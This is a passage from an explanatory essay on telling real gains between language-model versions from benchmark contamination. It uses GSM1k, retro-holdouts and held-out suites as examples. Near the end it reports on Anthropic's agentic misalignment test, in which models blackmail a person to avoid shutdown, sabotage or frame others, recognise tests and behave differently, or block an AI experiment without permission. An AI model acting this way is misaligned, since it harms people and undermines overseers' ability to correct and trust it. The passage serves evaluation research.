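Like the team behind Apertus 1.5, Lambert and colleagues kept separate development and held-out benchmarks. They did not look at scores on the held-out benchmarks, which they call the unseen suite, while developing the models. They designed the unseen tasks separately and dropped any training dataset that overlapped with them. When a dataset overlapped only with the development suite, they sometimes removed just the matching examples.

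These are the changes from the end of supervised fine-tuning to the final model, with one benchmark for each of five skills in each suite:

| Model | Development | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, average of five skills | 64.9 to 68.8 (+3.9) | 29.9 to 32.4 (+2.5) |
| 8B, mathematics | 31.5 to 43.7 (+12.2) | 32.3 to 35.4 (+3.1) |
| 70B, average of five skills | 78.1 to 80.7 (+2.6) | 41.0 to 44.4 (+3.4) |
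| 70B, mathematics | 53.7 to 63.0 (+9.3) | 49.7 to 49.8 (+0.1) |

On average, the later stages raised scores on both suites, but in mathematics most of the gain was confined to the development benchmark. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to formatting. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models had learned to use it everywhere. On the unseen benchmark, this interfered with their working and caused errors in the program that extracts the answers, so scoring errors may account for some of the missing gain.

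Instruction following provides a clearer case of tuning to the test. IFEval checks whether answers obey 25 kinds of rule that a program can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The team had GPT-4o write about 30,000 training queries around those 25 kinds, then wrote a new test with 52 other rules. An 8B model trained with the team's synthetic data, which also included mathematics and code, scored 72.8% on IFEval, against 53.6% without it. On the new test, the model scored 17.6% with the data and 18.0% without it. The data improved the score only on the benchmark used during development, and this did not require any test query to leak into training.

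The unseen suite has no safety benchmark. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better aligned, because safety training also targets particular kinds of request and could be tuned to its tests in the same way.

### Both versions and all their ancestors

Queries dropped from a refreshed training set are not held out, because the old version trained on them. It is safest to reserve the held-out queries before training the first version and never add them to a later training set.

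Held-out queries can also be contaminated through the base model. Suppose it memorised the answers to 30% of them, and both versions still answer those correctly. If the old version solves 60% of the remaining queries and the new one solves 62%, the overall scores are 72% and 73.4%, so the measured gain is 1.4 points instead of 2. Contamination that the versions share equally makes a real improvement look smaller, because the new version cannot improve on queries the old one already gets right. If further training weakens the memorisation more in one version than in the other, the measured gain can be too small or too large.

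Models that supply training data count as ancestors for this purpose. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote, and many developers have trained on it. Yang and colleagues found that it contained reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%). A developer who excluded HumanEval from both versions' training data could still have introduced these reworded problems by training the new version on CodeAlpaca.

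The developer of a fine-tuned model often doesn't know what data the base model trained on. Any public test may be in that data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that test questions also spread through blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions. Newly written queries are a good choice, as are queries from the developer's own users that nobody has published or passed on.

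If both versions come from the same base model, the developer can still use a public test, because both started with whatever the base had learned. Spiesberger and colleagues relied on this in their experiments with Qwen models, whose pretraining data they couldn't inspect. Sharing a base makes a large false gain less likely, though the measured gain may still be too small for the reason above.

A change of base between versions removes that protection. The newer base has usually trained on more recent text, which is more likely to contain a public benchmark, and filtering the fine-tuning data doesn't remove the benchmark from the base's training data. Lambert and colleagues had this difficulty when they compared their models with other developers' models, because their suite was unseen for Tülu 3 but they couldn't tell whether the others had trained on it. Spiesberger and colleagues advise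 reporting a second benchmark in such cases, from the same field and with model scores well above chance. If the new version gains on only one of the two, the cause may be contamination or a real skill that only that benchmark tests.

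## How are fresh queries written, and what have they shown?

Removing the problems a model has already seen from an old test sometimes leaves very few. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu, answers one HumanEval problem and then writes out the next few problems in the test, with their reference solutions and even a spelling mistake from the original. The model reproduced 96% of the 164 problems this way, so a developer who fine-tuned it and removed those problems from the test would have six left.

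The alternative is to use queries written after the developer trained both versions. Neither version can have memorised the answers to these queries, but they may be a poor sample of the target distribution, and some may closely resemble older queries.

To measure the newer version's gain, a developer gives the fresh queries to both versions. The queries can be harder or easier than an older test, as long as they represent the target distribution. But to measure how much the older test exaggerated the gain, the developer has to compare scores on the old and fresh queries, and a difference in difficulty can then be mistaken for contamination.

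### The next round of annotation

Meta's Llama 2 team got fresh queries with almost no extra work. Its annotators were already writing new queries every week, choosing between two answers to each, and marking how much better the chosen answer was. After training a new version, the team had both it and the previous version answer queries in the next round. The annotators' choices went into the reward model's training data as usual, but the team also used them to compare the two versions on new queries, as a last check that the new one had not got worse.

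These queries stop being fresh once the pipeline trains a model on them. If it trains version 6 on the queries that compared version 4 with version 5, comparing version 5 with version 6 requires new ones. The annotators also differ from ordinary users. For the safety data, Meta asked them to write adversarial queries, and someone who has spent weeks attacking one version may have learned its weaknesses.

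Data collected for training also needs care when it is used to compare versions. Meta's team varied the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and left out safety examples in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. A fair win rate must use the same temperature settings for both versions and include the omitted examples.

### Questions with a date

Fresh queries can also come from material published after the training data ends. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recent questions and programming problems, and AntiLeak-Bench builds questions from new facts. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which reviews these benchmarks, uses no questions and measures how well a model predicts newly published text. It compares base models, so it is of limited use for versions that differ only in their fine-tuning.

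Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an idea of how much the date can matter. They showed models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics tests and counted how often the model completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

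The Qwen team released its model between the two AIME competitions. Each has only 30 problems, so 20% is six problems, but the MATH-500 result leaves little doubt that Qwen had trained on many of the MATH-500 problems. When Wu and colleagues showed the models 80% of each problem, Qwen completed five of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, so some endings are evidently easy to guess.

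The main weakness of dated questions is that their difficulty and subject matter change from one batch to the next. Scores on this year's competition can't be compared with scores on last year's, so both versions of the model have to be tested on the same competition. A recent date also doesn't guarantee that the idea behind a problem is new.

Agents are harder to test because they can use tools while they work. Many coding tests use past bugs from public software projects, and Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, points out that an agent with internet access may find the published fix instead of solving the bug. A new version that had only become better at searching could then appear to be better at programming. Developers can prevent this by cutting off internet access during the test, unless they also want to measure searching.

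### Questions from a program

A program can generate as many new questions as the developer wants and compute the answers. Wu and colleagues used such a program to investigate reports from several teams that reinforcement learning made the Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong.

Wu and colleagues first reproduced the effect by rewarding each answer with a probability of one half, whether or not it was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose noticeably, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse. Part of Qwen's gain came from the input format. The base model did much worse when its input was formatted as a chat, and training mostly restored the score it could already reach without that format.

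They then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the five-step problems and tested it on the other 300, and did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. When they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

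They also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training algorithm limits how far an update should move each token's probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its earlier value. Averaged over random rewards, training pushes a probability up if it falls below the lower limit and down if it rises above the upper one. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly balance. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model is already confident about, which includes memorised answers but could include other habits.

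Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from random rewards. The recall rates are strong evidence of contamination, but the comparison doesn't show how many points it added, because arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics and the reward was different too. The arithmetic answers have many decimal places and the model rarely gets them exactly right, so it received partial credit for close answers, whereas on ordinary mathematics it received either full credit or none. A cleaner experiment would train the model once, with random rewards on ordinary mathematics problems, and score it on both MATH-500 and newly written problems of the same kind and difficulty.

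The finding also makes it harder to interpret the result of the model that scored 74% on MATH-500 after training on a single problem. That model was also from the Qwen2.5 family, so it may have already memorized many of the test answers.

Programs that generate queries tend to cover only a narrow range of questions. A program can easily generate a million sums, but varying the reasons someone might need them is much harder. If the pipeline also trains on the program's output, new queries from that program are only same-source held-out queries.

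### Questions from a model

A language model can write more varied questions than most programs can. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes FLAME, a system that generates problems on machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. To check whether models had memorised the problems, the team asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess parts that a model could reliably supply only from memory. All three guessed correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks. They were still right sometimes, and the team suspects this was because patterns in some problems gave the answer away.

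To test alignment, a developer can describe a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and have a model write situations that might bring it out. This is useful because few existing tests cover any one behaviour in depth. The main weakness is that the situations reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them, so that model should be unrelated to both versions being compared. If the developer used the same description to generate training data, the new situations may also closely resemble the training queries.

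Another problem with artificial situations, which Cursor notes, is that models may change their behaviour as they become more aware of being tested. If the new version is better at recognising a test, it may look better aligned without behaving any better in real use. Writing more situations of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

### GSM1k, a copy of a school mathematics test

The remaining method is to have people write a new version of an existing test, with different questions of the same kind and difficulty. This is the most expensive way to get fresh queries, but it can show how much scores on the original test had risen for reasons other than improved ability.

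*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. The team, at the data company Scale AI, used human writers because programs that vary the numbers in existing problems cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answers differed. This check and a further audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205. In total, the team paid annotators about $180,000.

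To check whether GSM1k matched GSM8K, the team showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. They picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

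Many models nevertheless scored lower on GSM1k. The table gives the drop in percentage points for some of them, first with worked examples from GSM8K's training set in the input, then with examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. A negative number means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | Drop with GSM8K examples | Drop with other examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yi 6B Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
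| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B RL | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems. The drop for an individual model depends a good deal on the set-up. DeepSeek Math's GSM8K score was 18.7% in the first set-up and 76.0% in the second, probably because the scoring program missed many correct answers in the first. Its apparent advantage on new problems in the first set-up is therefore weak evidence that it does better on them.

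### What GSM1k implies for two versions

A drop concerns one model, whereas a developer wants to know whether the old test got the gain right. If drop(M) is model M's score on the old test minus its score on the copy, then

gain on the old test − gain on the copy = drop(new) − drop(old).

If both versions drop by the same amount, the old test gives the right gain even though both of its scores are too high. Zhang, Da and colleagues didn't calculate gains, but their results include several base models and fine-tuned models made from them. These are the gains in percentage points from base to fine-tuned model:

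| Fine-tuned model | GSM8K examples: gain on GSM8K | GSM8K examples: gain on GSM1k | Other examples: gain on GSM8K | Other examples: gain on GSM1k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.0 | 24.2 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 9.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 10.5 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 32.6 |

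For most of the general assistants, the old test measured the gain from fine-tuning nearly correctly. With GSM8K examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 6.2 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but its base model scored 5.4 points lower, so whatever caused the drop was mostly present before fine-tuning. The larger Llama is an exception in only one set-up, where its base model unexpectedly did better on the new problems than on the old ones. Each score has a standard error of roughly a point, so differences of less than a point between the gains are not meaningful.

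Math-Shepherd is a mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that scores each step of a solution. GSM8K overstated its gain by 4.5 points in one set-up and 6.3 in the other. The fine-tuning itself seems to have created this extra advantage on GSM8K.

Math-Shepherd's drop probably didn't come from memorising the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned more tended to have larger drops (a modest rank correlation of 0.36), but Math-Shepherd assigned relatively little. The researchers suggest that it got information about how to solve GSM8K problems through its reward model. They also list training on similar data and choosing checkpoints by benchmark score as possible causes of such drops.

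### Harder questions or earlier exposure

A model's lower score on new questions may not be caused by exposure to the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

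Later models lost less accuracy on the new tests than earlier ones, even though researchers had been tuning models on the original benchmarks for about a decade. If that tuning had fitted the models to the particular test images, later models should have lost more, since more tuning had gone into them. On ImageNet, the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models barely changed. Somebody using the old test to choose between an older and a newer model would nearly always have chosen correctly, but would have underestimated the gain.

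Recht and colleagues split a model's drop in accuracy into three parts: the effect of fitting the model to the old test, the difference between the two sets of questions, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only a point or two. They attribute most of the drop to the difference between the two sets, because the new images seem to have been slightly harder.

To see how easily this could happen, they built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate images. For each image, they asked at least ten crowdworkers whether it showed the object it was supposed to show, and recorded the share who said yes. Then they changed only how they selected images by that share:

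| How they selected images | Average share who said yes | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the shares in the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed all three sets to remove wrong labels, yet average accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. The average share in the original test was 71%. The set closest to that figure had the largest drop in accuracy, so matching one measure of difficulty doesn't guarantee that two tests are equally hard.

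Harder questions can also change the size of a gain. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s, each image has a difficulty t, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The expected accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Making every image harder by the same amount lowers the value inside Φ equally for every model, but the drop in percentage points depends on the model's original score. If the value falls by 0.5, two versions that scored 60% and 62% now score 40.3% and 42.3%, and the gain is still 2 points. Versions that scored 90% and 92% now score 78.3% and 81.7%, so the gain grows from 2 points to 3.4. The gain changes even though none of these versions had any exposure to the old test. A developer who saw such a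 change between an old test and its copy could easily mistake the effect of difficulty for contamination.

There are two ways to separate difficulty from exposure. One is to match difficulty as closely as possible when writing the copy, as was done for GSM1k by counting steps and timing people. The other is to score, on both sets, a model that couldn't have seen the original, such as one trained before its publication. If that model's score drops by 8 points on the copy and the new version's by 10, most of the new version's drop probably comes from harder questions. This correction is approximate, because the same increase in difficulty can lower a strong model's score by more or less than a weak one's.

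A model that is too weak can't show whether the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The GSM1k team tested GPT-2 XL, which predates GSM8K, but it solved only 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones. It would have scored close to zero even if the new problems had been much harder.

The ImageNet result is good evidence that a drop can be harmless, but it doesn't show that language models are free of contamination. Researchers had tuned their image models on the old test without training directly on its images, whereas a language model may well have been trained on the test questions. Recht and colleagues also can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount, although this would not have affected comparisons between models.

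### Retro-holdouts

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, formalised how to write a matching copy of a test. They call the copy a retro-holdout. Its questions are written after the original test came out, but are similar enough that the test's authors could have set them aside from the start.

Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some of the original questions had been selected because GPT-3 answered them wrongly. Nobody could repeat that selection because the version of GPT-3 used was no longer available, so they matched only the unfiltered questions in the category of common misconceptions. They wrote the new questions without language models so that no model's habits would influence the result.

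A copy must pass four tests of whether the old and new questions come from the same distribution. It fails a test if the difference between them is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty | Score models from before the original's release on both sets | Differences of 1.3, 1.2 and 3.3 points for three models, all within the margin of error |
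| Similarity of meaning | Compare how alike the questions within each set are with the same figure for random mixtures of the two sets | p-value of 6.7% for the original set |
| Classifier | Train a small language model to tell old questions from new | 53.7% correct, against 50% by chance |
| People | Show two old questions and one new one, and ask which is new | 31.3% correct, against 33.3% by chance |

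Passing usually takes several attempts. The writers look at which words reveal that a question comes from the copy and which topics are missing, then revise the copy and test it again.

Haimes and colleagues then scored 20 models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points lower on the copy. GPT-3.5 dropped by 13.1 points, GPT-4 by 11.1 and Mistral 7B by 8.5. Unlike on GSM1k, models from leading companies also had large drops.

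Passing the tests means only that they detected no difference, and differences are hard to detect with few questions. For two of the three older models, the margins of error on the difficulty test were 7.4 and 8.0 points, almost as large as some of the drops the copy was meant to explain. Revising the questions until they pass also makes a pass less convincing.

Haimes and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying on weak models. A young pupil might score the same on a test of school mathematics as on one that mixes the easiest school problems with university ones, because the pupil fails the hard problems on both. To reduce this risk, they gave the older models example questions and let them choose several answers.

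TruthfulQA may have used the best-known misconceptions first, leaving more obscure ones for the copy. A strong model would have read more corrections of the well-known ones, while an older model might have got both kinds wrong. Some of the drop could then come from how well known the misconceptions are, not from exposure to the benchmark. The drops are large enough that exposure is still a likely cause of much of them, but the figures are less precise than they look.

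The team also applied its tests to 50 published GSM1k problems. The classifier distinguished them from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, and they failed the test of meaning with a p-value of 3.0%. But a difference in wording does not necessarily make a problem harder. Some of the 50 may not even belong to GSM1k, because the GSM1k team has corrected its published list, which had included some problems from an unfinished version of the set.

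### Altered coding tasks and remembered rules

Writing a whole copy by hand is slow, and some recent benchmarks alter existing tasks instead. DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, should be difficult to contaminate. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote all 113 tasks from scratch, and the agents work without internet access. MaxxBench takes 89 of those tasks, changes the requirements or the starting code, and updates the tests to match. The changes can be as small as requiring lowercase file names.

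In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, so the original tasks may have favoured it somewhat, but both models had large drops. The extra requirements could also make the altered tasks harder. As with ImageNet, we can't tell from the drops alone how much of the decline comes from the models' familiarity with the original tasks.

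Evidence about what a model remembers doesn't depend on matching queries for difficulty. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to complete on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. One task asks for a piece of four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for such cases in K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1. When the models were asked for a list of instructions instead, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. An automatic judge identified these cases, and a model could guess some of the rules, such as those on vocal ranges, which follow well-known conventions. But guessing doesn't easily explain why, in Schaeffer and Räuker's original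 study, K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task's instructions to contradict it.

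## How different from the training data should the test be?

Even fresh queries can resemble the training data closely or hardly at all. A developer who trained the new version on word problems from a generator could test it on more problems from that generator, on problems that teachers wrote, or on whatever customers ask.

Held-out queries from the same source as the training queries show whether the new version learned the skill or only memorised answers. The new version still has an advantage on them, because it has practised that kind of query. An independent test, made outside the pipeline, shows how well the skill transfers to other kinds of query.

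In the running example, the new version leads by 15 points on its training queries and by 2 on the target distribution. Suppose it leads by 8 points on new queries from the generator that produced the training queries. Then 7 of the 15 points came from training on those exact training queries, 6 came from training on the kind of query the generator produces, and users would benefit from only the remaining 2.

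### Acquisition, transfer and retention

In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, Schröder (2026) measured both kinds of gain on the same models. Two open Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to edit files in Vim, a text editor controlled by typed commands. A larger model wrote practice tasks from the Vim manual and supplied most of the solutions, and a program checked that each solution produced the right files. Schröder kept a tenth of the tasks out of training. The independent test was a 100-task exam that people had written for a Vim course, and no stage of the pipeline read those tasks.

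After each round, Schröder compared the new version with the last accepted one, or with the untrained model in the first round. Write H for the held-out tasks from this round's generator, H_j for those from an earlier round j, and X for the examination. Then

acquisition = A(new, H) − A(old, H)

transfer = A(new, X) − A(old, X)

retention: A(new, H_j) − A(old, H_j) is at least −5 percentage points for every earlier round j.

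The pipeline accepted a new version if it clearly beat the old one on H and met the retention condition. The examination did not affect the decision.

After the first round, the 8B model passed 85 of 224 attempts at the held-out tasks, while the untrained model passed 9. On the examination it passed 25 of 400 attempts, and the untrained model passed none. The table gives the first-round gains in percentage points:

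| Model and practice tasks | Acquisition | Transfer | Transfer as a share of acquisition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, larger tasks, one run | 33.9 | 6.3 | 0.18 |
| 4B, larger tasks, one run | 25.9 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| 4B, larger tasks, three runs | 17.2 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| 4B, smaller tasks, three runs | 51.3 | 1.8 | 0.04 |

With the larger tasks, the gain on the examination was between a tenth and a fifth of the gain on the generator's own tasks. The result from three runs is the most reliable of these. Schröder excludes the 8B examination result from the paper's claims because 9 of the untrained model's 400 attempts were lost to technical failures.

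The smaller tasks, which the larger model wrote one manual section at a time, produced by far the most acquisition but less transfer. A developer who chose between the two kinds of practice by their same-source gains would have picked the smaller tasks, which led to worse examination results despite supplying three times as many training examples. The two acquisition figures aren't really comparable, because each comes from its own set of held-out tasks. Schröder doesn't attribute the difference in transfer to how the tasks were written, since the larger tasks were also harder and the model had seen each example about twice as often.

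The examination was very hard for small models, so its results don't show that four fifths or more of the skill failed to carry over. Even the larger model that wrote the practice tasks passed only 62% of its attempts. The same course has 228 easier exercises, none of which any of the models had trained on. A 4B model trained on the larger tasks passed 378 of 912 attempts at these, while the untrained model passed 138. This gain of 26 points on an independent test is larger than the 17 points that such models gained on the generator's tasks.

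Nearly all of the 26-point gain came from exercises that each involved a single idea. On exercises that combined several ideas, as the examination tasks do, every model stayed close to zero. How much of a gain seems to carry over therefore depends on the difficulty of the independent test as well as on its distance from the training data. Schröder calls the measurement exploratory, and of the three runs, the one measured happened to have the most examination passes, but the gain is too large to be luck alone.

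### Why the later rounds settled nothing

Schröder ran two more rounds with each model. Averaged over repeated training runs, the new versions led by 1.2 to 6.1 points on the held-out tasks of their own round. On the examination, the first run of each step gave these passes out of 400 attempts:

| Step | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, second round | 30 | 30 |
| 8B, third round | 32 | 32 |
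| 4B, second round | 12 | 11 |
| 4B, third round | 12 | 13 |

These figures are about as consistent with continued transfer as with transfer having stopped. If a tenth to a fifth of the acquisition still carried over, the examination gain would be only 0.1 to 1.3 points, and an examination of 100 tasks can't reliably detect a gain below about 2.8 points. One of the 8B models passed 25 attempts on its first run of the examination and 30 on its second.

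Even the acquisition in these rounds is uncertain, because the runs recorded how many attempts passed but not which task each attempt belonged to. The models made four attempts at each task, so eleven extra passes could come from eleven tasks or from only three, and three tasks would be much weaker evidence of a general improvement. Each round also used a more demanding kind of task than the last. Only the new version had practised that kind, so some of its lead may have come from that first exposure.

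Every later version met the retention condition, with differences on earlier rounds' tasks ranging from −2.7 to +6.7 points. However, the condition allows a loss of 5 points, which is about as large as the later gains, so a version could pass while losing as much on old tasks as it gained on new ones.

In a separate experiment, a 4B model learned to predict what short programs in the language Lua would print. The model wrote its own practice programs, and the pipeline tested each new version on further programs the model had written to decide whether to accept it. The pipeline accepted all four versions. On a test drawn from a separate generator, the first two versions showed clear gains of 5.1 and 1.6 points, but the next two gained 1.2 and 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The pipeline's own test was therefore more lenient than the independent one, although the last two versions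 may have improved slightly.

### Training Claude on scenarios like the test

A developer can also greatly improve a model's score on an alignment test without improving the model much elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic published a test of what it calls agentic misalignment. A model acts as an agent in a fictional organisation, with a goal and some tools, and discovers that it could advance the goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one scenario the model learns that the company is going to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail that person. In other scenarios it could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call this kind of tempting set-up a honeypot.

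Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of cases. They began with the most direct approach. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like those in the test, collected answers, discarded those in which the model misbehaved, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the rest.

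That made surprisingly little difference, so they changed how they collected the answers. They added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. The model declined the bait in both sets of answers, but in the second set it more often reasoned about its values instead of just ignoring it.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
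| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, misbehaviour removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, better-reasoned answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The scenario training did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits, although it looks like a near-complete success judged by this test alone. In these audits, one model simulates many different situations for the model under study, and another scores its behaviour.

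The last row of the table comes from very different data. In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma: they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. Claude talks it through with them, but has no tools and takes no action. This dataset matched the effect of the large scenario dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

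Two models that both scored about 1% on the test differed on the audit. The test was close to a set of held-out queries from the same source as the training data for the model trained on scenarios, but it was much closer to an independent test for the model trained on advice. A low score was therefore better evidence of a general change in the model trained on advice.

Distance alone doesn't explain why the advice data worked so well. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote every answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved on the test 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the scenario answers, so the two datasets differ in quality as well as in distance from the test.

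They consider it risky to train on scenarios similar to the test because this makes misalignment harder for the developer to detect without doing much to reduce it. The honeypots were useful because a model that misbehaved in them probably had a wider problem. After training on similar scenarios, a model can pass the honeypots and still have that problem.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successors

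Of its released models, Anthropic has trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 runs of an expanded version of the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

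Other figures from Anthropic complicate this. On the company's broad audit, Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was more than 50% better than Sonnet 4's. Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's best model on the same measure before Opus 4.5, according to the Opus 4.5 system card. On a public version of the audit, only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came close to Opus 4.5. So the two models whose training data resembled the test had also improved broadly. Released models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so none of these comparisons isolates what the scenarios contributed. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence on this because the team varied only the added training data.

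The scenarios may also have taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests. Its responses mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than those of earlier models. Anthropic found that internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content grew stronger during fine-tuning, particularly on scenarios like those in the training data. When researchers suppressed the signals for being in a test, misbehaviour increased in some settings, though never beyond the level of Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Recognising tests therefore accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

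Anthropic went further with Haiku 4.5 and withheld the full results of the agentic misalignment test. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company says it did not trust the results to represent real situations because the model so often showed that it recognised the scenarios.

Unfamiliar tests don't remove this difficulty, because a model can recognise a test it was never trained on. Anthropic observed that models which say they are being tested rarely go on to do harm. It cites the same observation from a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly.

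For Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped the honeypot scenarios from training and used dilemmas that users bring to Claude. An early snapshot was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but by the end of training Opus 4.5 mentioned it about as often. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a request also taught it to consider that the request might be a test. Suppressing the signals related to recognising tests in Opus 4.5 increased misbehaviour only slightly, in a few settings, so its good scores seem to depend less on that recognition.

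Searching for new situations still finds failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios and revised them until some model misbehaved. In one, the model works on an AI research project and has objected to the next experiment. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20, although both always told the team. They had developed this scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are weak evidence of which version is better.

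### Faults that a distant test misses

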